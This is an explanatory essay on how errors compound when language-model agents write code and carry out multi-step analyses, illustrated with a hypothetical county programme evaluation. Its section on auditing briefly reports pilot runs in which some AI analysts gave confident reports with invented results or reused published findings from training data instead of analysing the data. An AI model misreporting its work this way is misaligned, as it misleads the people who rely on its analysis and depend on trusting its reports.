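# How errors compound when language models write code and run multi-step analyses

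## What these pipelines do and where chance enters

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. By itself, the model can describe a data analysis but cannot carry one out. It can do so when a developer connects it to tools such as a Python session, a database or a file system. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with such tools, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again. A pipeline is a sequence of steps, some done by a model and some by ordinary programs, that turns data and a question into a conclusion.

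Researchers already use such pipelines to run whole analyses. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agent that redid published studies of a US cancer registry and reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a model receives the original dataset and one statistical claim, then writes and runs code to reproduce the claim. Both projects had published results to compare with, but a public agency that commissions a new analysis has none, so it has to base its trust on how the pipeline works and how it goes wrong.

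### The loop

Take an imaginary county that pays nurses to visit people at home after a hospital stay. It asks an agent whether the visits reduce readmissions, and whether the programme should keep its funding. What happens next follows a cycle that Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

Here $S_r$ is everything the agent has available at round $r$: the county's question, the conversation so far, the tools, and the files. The model samples text $Y_r$ based on this, including a program, such as ten lines of Python that load the discharge table and count its rows by year. Software around the model extracts the program, which is the action $A_r$. An ordinary Python interpreter runs it, and its output, a table or an error message, is the observation $O_r$. The software adds the observation to the model's context (the text that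 the model receives on its next call), and the next round begins.

The model therefore works from what its programs print, which is rarely the whole dataset. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data-analysis agents, defines the agent's observation as only a partial view of the data. An agent that prints five rows out of 40,000 writes its next program based on those five. The survey also contrasts agents with older workflow software such as Airflow, which runs a graph of tasks that a developer defined in advance. An agent chooses each action after seeing the last result, so two runs can differ in which steps they include and in how well they carry them out.

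A working pipeline needs few tools. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave each "AI analyst" a dataset, a hypothesis, a Python session, a command shell and a file editor. Each analyst had up to 250 messages or 60 minutes to produce its final report without human intervention.

### The county's analysis in six steps

An agent would probably break the county's question down roughly like this, and every step has its own way of going wrong.

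1. Find the files. The agent needs the hospitals' discharge records and the programme's log of visits. It might pick up an old extract that leaves out one hospital.
2. Clean the records. It removes duplicates, repairs dates and deals with gaps. It might count a transfer between two hospitals as a discharge followed by a readmission.
3. Label the discharge notes. A model reads each free-text note and marks the stay as planned (a scheduled operation, for instance) or unplanned, because the visits can only be expected to prevent unplanned ones. Notes on visited patients often mention a scheduled nurse appointment, and the model might take the word "scheduled" as a sign that the stay was planned.
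4. Join the tables. A program matches patients to visits by patient number. If one table stores the numbers as text and the other as integers, leading zeros disappear from the integers, and some visited patients end up in the unvisited group.
5. Estimate the effect. A program compares readmissions with and without visits, adjusting for differences such as age and diagnosis. It might also adjust for whether patients took their medicines after discharge, which is one of the things the nurses are there to change.
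6. Write the recommendation. The model turns the estimate into advice. It might read an uncertain estimate as proof that the visits do nothing, and advise the county to end them.

An error at any of these points can affect the recommendation, so people often make a first estimate of the whole pipeline's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps.

One agent can do all six in a single context, or an orchestrating model can divide them among other agents. In the usual arrangement, described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent makes a plan, writes instructions for several subagents, collects their results, decides whether it needs more and combines them. Each subagent has its own context, so the system can take in more material than one context holds, and the subagents can work at the same time. On Anthropic's internal research test,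 this design beat a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

Delegation also adds a kind of error that a lone agent does not have. In an early version of Anthropic's system, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In the county's case, a lead agent would make a similar mistake if it told a subagent to label the notes but did not define "planned". Anthropic also warned in June 2025 that these systems were poorly suited to work with many dependencies between agents. Most of the county's analysis has such dependencies, since the join needs the cleaned records and the estimate needs the join.

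### Random writing, fixed execution

Chance enters whenever the model generates text, which it does to write the program, interpret its output and choose what to do next. A saved program, however, gives the same answer on the same data every time, as long as the software versions stay the same and any routine that draws random numbers starts from a fixed seed. A statistician who has never used a language model can open the file, find the line that joins the tables and check it.

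The labelling step doesn't fit this division because the model produces the data itself, one judgement per note. A program that calls the model again may get different labels. Storing the labels in a table once, and having every later program read that table, avoids this problem. The analyst also has to take a snapshot of live data because setting a seed doesn't stop a database from changing, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

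How much chance there is in the writing depends partly on a setting called temperature. For each candidate token $i$ the model computes a raw score $z_i$. The software then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A low temperature $T$ concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next moves, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T=1$, the top-scoring move, looking up the order, has a probability of 64%, so the agent does something else in more than a third of runs. That probability rises to 87% at $T=0.5$ and falls to 45% at $T=2$. The formula is undefined at $T=0$ because it would divide by zero, so software generally takes the top-scoring token every time at that setting.

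A different token in a chat often changes only the wording, but in an agent it can end up inside a program. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that keeps only "active" records in one run and both "active" and "pending" records in another. If the county's program kept "scheduled" visits as well as "completed" ones, it would count people no nurse ever reached.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

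A model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove chance. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

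The cause is a combination of rounding and server traffic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, which vary in size with how busy it is. Its routines add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so a change in traffic can change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab showed that the model's calculation repeats exactly when the server handles exactly the same set of requests, contrary to a popular explanation that blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel processors.

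Both birthplaces are correct, and one prompt to one model is not enough to estimate how often a flipped token would alter a number in an analysis. The effect extends beyond prose style, though. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites earlier work that found variation at temperature zero in final answers and in generated code.

Engineers can fix this by using routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 of the Feynman texts came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, they increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. Later designs try to reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) enforces determinism only for the requests that need it, such as evaluation runs and safety audits, and *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard routines but fixes the size and layout of the batch. *Reproducibility is the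 New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit, which seems right.

But only whoever runs the server can apply the fix, and the county would most likely rent its model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and offers them a seed and a system fingerprint to help track the changes. Some current models no longer let users change the temperature. OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, reports in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, and it reports the same of Claude Opus 4.7. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 mini supports only the default value of 1. Anyone who plans to make an agent repeatable by turning the temperature down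 should first check that they can still change it.

### Crashes, silent errors and the wrong question

A crash is the least harmful kind of failure because the program stops, the error message enters the context, and the agent usually gets a chance to repair the code. If the mismatched patient numbers in the county's join had caused a crash, they would have delayed the analysis by a minute.

The join can finish without a crash or warning and still produce a table that counts some visited patients as unvisited. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong result that looks normal. Silent errors are a common way for data-analysis agents to fail. They accounted for about seven in ten of the zero-scored runs that Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited for one such agent in *Fail Loudly*.

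A pipeline can also correctly answer a different question from the one it was given. Suppose the county wants to know how offering the visits affects readmissions, and the agent compares patients who completed every visit with everybody else. Each line of code may be correct and the number accurate, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of offering the visits, since people well enough to complete them all may differ from the rest in other ways. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analysis sets out to estimate the estimand, and here the agent has substituted a different one. Checking the code for bugs won't reveal this; somebody has to compare the code with the question. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand before any of their AI analysts started, so that two runs could not seem to disagree merely because one reported an odds ratio and the other a difference in risk.

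### Three meanings of "sound"

People who call a pipeline "sound" may mean that it is usually right, that it is reproducible, or that it can be audited. A pipeline can have any one of these properties without the others.

Reproducibility is the easiest to get and to overrate. The county's saved program is perfectly reproducible, but its faulty join puts the same patients in the wrong group on every run. The word also covers two tests. Rerunning the saved program tests whether the reported number came from that program and that data. Giving the question to a fresh agent tests whether the conclusion holds under a new set of random choices. A pipeline can pass the first test and fail the second.

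To audit an analysis, an outsider needs more than the final report; they must be able to trace the conclusion back through the choices that led to it. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some AI analysts produced confident reports with wholly invented results, while others repeated published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset. To catch such cases, the team had a second model read the full transcript of every run, including the code and its output, and compare the reported figures with what the programs had computed. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the context the model received, each tool call and its result, and any retries. Yan and colleagues go further and make the agent declare the inputs and arguments of each operation, so that software can compare them with the data while the analysis is still running.

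A single run cannot show that a pipeline is usually right, even if the code is clean and the log is complete. Showing that takes many runs on questions with known answers, or an argument from the reliability of the pipeline's parts. The county has only one dataset and one recommendation, so it will have to estimate the error rate from other evidence.

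## The multiplication argument and its assumptions

Suppose the agent doing the county's six-step analysis finds the right files in 99% of runs and, once it has them, cleans the records correctly 97% of the time. It then gets both steps right in 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%, of runs. Multiplying by similarly invented rates of 90% for labelling the notes, 97% for the join, 92% for the estimate and 95% for the recommendation reduces the share of runs with all six steps right to about 73%. More than a quarter of the analyses therefore contain an error, even though no step fails more than 10% of the time.

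In general,

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that step $i$ goes right, given that every earlier step did. With that definition the formula is an ordinary rule of probability and holds for any pipeline. The trouble is that nobody knows the values of $p_i$ for this agent and this county's records. An analyst who wants a number will usually pick one success rate $p$ for every step, perhaps from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and the product becomes $p^n$. That is a much stronger claim about how the pipeline behaves.

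### From missiles to language models

Reliability engineers call this product rule Lusser's law, after the German aircraft engineer Robert Lusser. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1 missiles all failed during the Second World War, although their builders had tried hard to get high-quality parts. Lusser joined as a consultant and worked out that if a missile needs every component to function, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities.

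Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, showed American engineers that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. He also calculated that if the air force would accept 5% of missiles aborting, each component could have a failure rate of 1% in a missile made of five large components, but only 0.1% in one made of 50 smaller components.

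In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun applied the same formula to autoregressive language models, meaning models that produce each token from the tokens before it. He wrote $e$ for the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

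which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesign he favours is a system that plans by predicting the consequences of its actions.

LeCun's $n$ is the number of tokens, while the county's $n$ is the number of steps in an analysis, and the two error rates differ greatly. Suppose one step is writing a 500-token program, and the program is right 95% of the time. If the risk were the same at every token, about one token in 10,000 would make the program wrong. At an error rate of 1% per token, the figure people often use to illustrate the argument, fewer than one such program in 100 would be correct. Many tokens, such as the words of a comment or the name of a variable, also don't affect whether a program is right. The county therefore can't use a per-token rate without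 first converting it into a rate per step.

### What the formula implies for long tasks

The table shows how quickly $p^n$ falls. Its last column gives the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run drops to one half.

| Success rate per step | 6 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 12% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
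| 99% | 94% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 98% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 6,931 |

A run of 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing without an error, and a run of 100 steps at 99% has a 37% chance. The expected number of errors, $n(1-p)$, is exactly one in both cases. When error rates are small, the chance of a faultless run depends almost entirely on that number: $p^n \approx \exp(-n(1-p))$. For a 100-step run to be faultless 99% of the time, the expected number of errors can be only about 0.01, so each step has to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

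Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. Setting $p^H$ equal to a target success rate $s$ and solving for the length $H$ gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If the target is a 50% chance of completing the whole task, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the feasible task from about 69 steps to about 693. On a benchmark of single steps, the same improvement would add only 0.9 percentage points to the score. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress can seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task that models can finish keeps growing exponentially. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has found such exponential growth for software tasks.

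The optimism depends partly on the scale used to express accuracy. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine out of every ten errors and makes the feasible length ten times as long. Razied, a commenter whose defence of LeCun appears in a LessWrong post discussed below, used the same relationship to argue for pessimism, on the grounds that halving the error rate is a great achievement but only doubles the length of text a model can sustain. Both readings are correct. Which one matters more depends on how hard it is for developers to keep halving the error rate, and that can't be worked out from the formula.

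The number of steps a model can complete also falls quickly as the required success rate for the whole run rises. A model with a 99.9% success rate per step can complete 693 steps if half the runs may fail, 51 if one in 20 may fail, and only 10 if one in 100 may fail. A county deciding whether to close a programme would want a success rate higher than 50%.

### When the error rate is not constant

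*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind LeCun's formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. Each assumption can fail separately, with different effects.

Unequal rates make little difference by themselves. If ten of 20 steps never fail and the other ten succeed 90% of the time, the average is still 95%, and the chance of a faultless run is 35% instead of 36%. The change is much bigger if longer tasks don't contain proportionally more risky steps. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this case for tokens. They separate $k$ "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine:

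$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Suppose a text has ten key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the other tokens are almost never wrong. The text is then correct about 90% of the time, whether it has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. The county's analysis could be similar, since the agent has to decide only once what counts as a planned stay, however long its program gets.

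The slower decay depends on the assumption that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, which has little evidence behind it. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If that share were the same at every length, success would still fall exponentially, with a smaller exponent. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and they call their framework a synthesis rather than a derivation.

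The error rate can also rise during a run. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on repetitive tasks, accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences and then collapsed faster than exponentially. For example, if the error rate starts at 0.02% and grows by 0.02 percentage points at each step, 96% of runs are still faultless after 20 steps, compared with 82% at a constant error rate of 1%. After 100 steps the two are about equal, at roughly 36%, and after 200 steps the rising rate leaves about 2% of runs faultless, compared with 13% for the constant one. Someone who tested a model with this rising error rate only on short tasks would badly overestimate its reliability on long ones.

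### When errors share a cause

Errors in one run often have a common source. For example, in one run out of ten the agent might misread the hospitals' codebook, the document that explains what each column means, and then get 41% of its steps wrong. In the other nine runs, it understands the codebook and gets 1% of its steps wrong. The average error rate is 5%, so if errors were independent, 36% of 20-step runs would be faultless. The true figure is about 74%, because most of the errors occur in runs that have already failed.

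This agrees with the exact product at the start of the section. A step that follows a string of correct steps is probably in one of the good runs, so its $p_i$ is higher than its average success rate. Multiplying the average rates therefore gives an answer that is too low.

PTC's *Product Rule*, a help page from a maker of engineering software, describes the extreme case, in which two components always fail together. If the system needs both, it is as reliable as one component alone, which is better than the product of the two reliabilities. If one component is a backup for the other, the system is less reliable than the usual calculation predicts. Carhart's paper gives the example of a missile guidance system that works 75% of the time, so it fails in one flight out of four. If two of these systems are installed side by side and fail independently, both will fail in only one flight out of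 16, which raises reliability to 94%. If whatever breaks one also breaks the other, reliability stays at 75%.

Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance that a chain of steps succeeds and overestimates how much a second opinion helps. A county that had the same model do the analysis twice would risk putting too much trust in agreement between the two results.

### When the agent can repair its errors

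Lusser's law fits a missile because a valve that sticks in flight stays stuck, but an agent can go back and fix an earlier mistake. For example, it may join the tables, notice that only 12 of 3,000 visited patients matched, and correct the patient numbers before continuing.

The simplest way to include repair is a model with two states, in which the work so far is either right or wrong. At each step, work that is right goes wrong with probability $a$, and work that is wrong becomes right again with probability $r$. If $\pi_t$ is the probability that the work is right after step $t$, then

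$$\pi_{t+1} = (1-a)\,\pi_t + r\,(1-\pi_t)$$

In the long run, the number of runs going wrong at each step balances the number that recover. Setting $\pi_{t+1}$ equal to $\pi_t$ gives

$$\pi^* = \frac{r}{a+r}$$

With a 2% chance of going wrong and a 30% chance of repair at each step, $\pi^* = 0.30/0.32$, or about 94%. If a run begins with everything right, its chance of being right is already very close to this level after ten steps, and it stays there however long the task lasts. The chance of 100 steps without any error is only $0.98^{100}$, or 13%. An average run of 100 steps goes wrong about twice and stays wrong for a little over three steps each time. The 6% of runs that end wrong do so mostly because of errors near the end that the agent has had no time to fix.

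The 13% and the 94% measure different things about the same runs. "No error ever" counts a run as a failure if the agent made any mistake, even one it later corrected. "Right at the end" counts only the final result. Sinha and colleagues define task accuracy by the strict count, so their horizon formula gives the length of a run without mistakes. For the county's estimate, only the final result matters, so a failed join does no harm once the agent has repaired it. The strict count is the right one when the agent takes actions it cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of the visit log or emailing patients that their nurse will no longer come.

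The 94% depends heavily on the repair rate. At 5% instead of 30%, the long-run figure falls to 71%, and at 2% it falls to 50%. A single repair rate also ignores the difference between visible and silent errors. Suppose half of the errors are crashes or obviously absurd results, which the agent repairs at the 30% rate, and the other half are silent errors that it never discovers. The chance of avoiding every silent error over 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and the occasional unrepaired crash lowers the chance of a right result to about 35%. Accuracy again decays exponentially with the number of steps, but only because of the silent errors. Checks matter for long tasks mainly because they can expose such errors so that the agent can repair them.

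### The replies to LeCun

In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He also granted that developers can train a model on the questions people commonly ask, perhaps 80% of them, but argued that an enormous number of unusual prompts would remain. By September 2025 he had added "assuming independence of errors" to his slide, as the trade publication PPC Land reported from a seminar at New York University, but his conclusion had not changed.

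The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* reproduces Razied's account of why the errors should compound. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer it has to continue from its own text. If it wrongly writes during a chess game that the queen has been captured, it continues as though that were true, and its later moves make less and less sense. Razied thought that training could fix this only with a collection of model mistakes and corrections many times bigger than the internet. The post argues in reply that a model might need to learn only how to correct small deviations before they grow, and that human language may contain enough of the patterns of human thought to teach it how. This is possible, but the post doesn't test it and describes the argument as hand-waving.

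A comment under the post, which Arbuzov and colleagues attribute to the writer Gwern, contains a simpler objection. A model that reasons in writing before it answers sometimes writes down a wrong intermediate result, notices the problem and ends with the right answer. The probability of a wrong answer then rises and falls again, which cannot happen if errors only accumulate. This refutes the claim that a model can never recover, but it doesn't establish how often models recover, and the two-state calculation shows how much depends on that frequency.

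Another commenter fell back on a different claim. If a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, a long text by the model becomes exponentially less probable, as human writing, than a typical human text of the same length. The ratio of the first probability to the second shrinks like $e^{-n\tau}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ measures the mismatch per token. The mathematics is plausible, but an improbable text need not be wrong. A county report in slightly odd English would be very unlikely to come from a human analyst, yet its estimate could still be correct. The real concern is that a model may become less reliable as the text it has written moves further from anything in its training data, and whether this happens has to be measured.

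Defenders of the formula can also keep it by defining $e$ to cover only errors from which the model never recovers, so that an answer containing a mistake and its correction counts as correct. Miranda defines $e$ this way. The exponential then still holds, but nobody can find $e$ by counting mistakes, since many of them will turn out to be harmless. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead requires of its quality measure that extending two texts never brings them closer together, so later tokens cannot undo an earlier error. This is reasonable for a transcript in which every word has to match, but harder to defend for a program, where a later line can replace a faulty function and make the whole program work.

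Miranda's own reply is the most useful because it proposes a way to test the formula. He accepts the algebra but asks whether systems that combine a model with a strict checker behave as it predicts. He proposes running such a system on tasks of many lengths, plotting its success rate against length, and seeing whether the geometric curve or a two-state model with repair fits better. On a logarithmic scale, $(1-e)^n$ is a straight line that keeps falling, while the two-state curve levels off. Miranda reports no results from this test. He also points out that if repair explains the difference, the important contrast is between models with and without a checker, and there would be no need to abandon autoregressive models altogether.

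LeCun's algebra is therefore sound, but it doesn't show that language models are doomed, because it assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate and are never repaired. Whether a real agent fits those assumptions is an empirical question, and the answer varies by task, so the county should treat its 73% as provisional. The figure is too low if the agent catches some of its mistakes before it writes the recommendation, or if the step rates are averages over good and bad runs. It is too high if those rates come from tasks easier than the county's, or if the agent makes more errors as the run goes on.

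## How the error rate changes during a long run

The county's 73% came from six success rates, one for each step. An actual agent may read thousands of discharge notes and run dozens of small programs, and its chance of making a mistake can change along the way. Some researchers study this change by scoring every step within a run, and others compare success rates on short and long tasks. Their results seem to conflict. Within a run, a mistake makes further mistakes more likely, but across tasks, the risk of failure per minute of work appears to fall as tasks get longer.

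### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can keep carrying out a simple instruction that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

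In one test, seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

A constant error rate of about 5% per turn would produce the same drop, so the team also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy by this measure still fell during the run, which means the models were getting worse at the same simple addition.

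Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues gave models conversations in which a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone has some effect. This drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) remained almost perfectly accurate. Adding errors to the history reduced accuracy in models of every size, and adding more errors reduced it further. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce likely continuations, and a wrong sum is a likely continuation of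 a conversation full of wrong sums.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer, did not show self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. This may be because their training rewards right answers instead of likely text. They may also have worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models, which supports the second explanation. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning.

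The team then gave each model all its words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. In these 2025 results, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six steps.

The county's agent would use a Python program for its sums, so the county cannot use these counts to judge how long its analysis can safely be. Labelling the discharge notes is closer to what Sinha and colleagues tested, because the model repeats one small judgement thousands of times. If it labels every note in a single conversation, its wrong labels stay in its context and may lead it to make more. Sending each note in a fresh request would avoid that. Sinha and colleagues did not test labelling itself, but they found self-conditioning in more realistic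 agent tasks, including online shopping.

### Mistakes in real agent runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied mistakes that agents made on their own. They collected 2,620 runs and analysed 2,518. In 565 of these the agent repaired a software project, in 1,851 it worked through a task in a command-line terminal (which the paper calls computer use), and in 102 it analysed biological data. The software and terminal runs averaged about 30 steps.

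A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision rather than just looking something up, the decision was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled their disagreements. The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. For the later steps of the software and terminal runs, the team checked and standardised labels from existing datasets.

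In software runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A step was therefore about 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one in software runs, and about 11 times as likely in terminal runs.

Compounding the average error rate over every step would again underestimate the share of runs with no errors. For a 28-step software run, the average rate gives an error-free share of 25%, whereas the 3.0% error rate after correct steps gives about 43%.

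The two rates do not establish that each mistake causes the next, because a shared cause, such as a misread codebook, could also produce them. If 12% of runs had 40% of their steps wrong at random and the rest had no mistakes, the software figures would be about the same, even though no mistake caused another. Rahman and colleagues also had a model classify each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one, which provides some further evidence. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A second model agreed with these classifications fairly well (kappa 0.64). The planted errors in the running-sum experiment are stronger evidence of causation, because the researchers chose which answers would be wrong. Some of the clustering in real runs is probably causal, but nobody has measured how much.

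Recovery from the first mistake depended heavily on the kind of work. Software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, compared with 19% for terminal agents. The software agents' own reasoning missed the error in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message exposed it, and a passing test later confirmed the repair. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a fix, so they stayed stuck.

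This explanation is plausible, though the terminal tasks may have been harder to rescue for other reasons. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery figures as directional because they come from smaller samples. The biology runs are the most similar to the county's analysis, and there the agents both missed their mistakes and failed to fix them. A county dataset does not come with a test suite either, so if the join loses some of the visited patients, no test will fail unless somebody has written one.

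In 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself, so a reader who checks only the agent's final actions will miss most failures. About 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, because the failure built up gradually over several weak decisions.

### A half-life for agents

METR measures success on whole tasks, not single steps. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, has an agent attempt it, and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

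The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for these curves. Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute of the task given no failure so far, is the same throughout. Success then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

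Here $S(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$. In this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The model also gives the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about 1/7 of it, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of it.

A constant hazard fit the models' results reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. The fit was worse for people. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%.

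Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. This standard model from survival analysis adds a parameter $k$ for the way the hazard changes:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

The hazard is constant if $k$ is 1, which gives Ord's original formula, and falls as tasks get longer if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but $k$ hardly changed between generations.

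### From 12 hours to 37 seconds

The value of $k$ matters little near the 50% horizon and a great deal far away from it. Solving the Weibull formula for the task length at which 99% of attempts succeed gives

$$T_{99} = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}$$

The fraction in brackets is about 0.0145. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours (720 minutes), a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes (720 × 0.0145). With $k=0.6$, the fraction is raised to the power 1.67 and becomes 0.00086, so the 99% horizon is about 37 seconds.

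| Human time for the task | Success, constant hazard | Success, Weibull with $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 37 seconds | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard therefore helps someone who wants an agent to attempt a very long project and can discard the failures, but it is a problem for the county, which wants a short analysis to be right almost every time.

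The 37-second figure is only a rough estimate. It would be 9 seconds if $k$ were 0.5 and 102 seconds if $k$ were 0.7. With the human value of 0.37, a person with a 12-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of half a second, which is hard to interpret as a fact about people. Ord also warns that METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not report them. To do so, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

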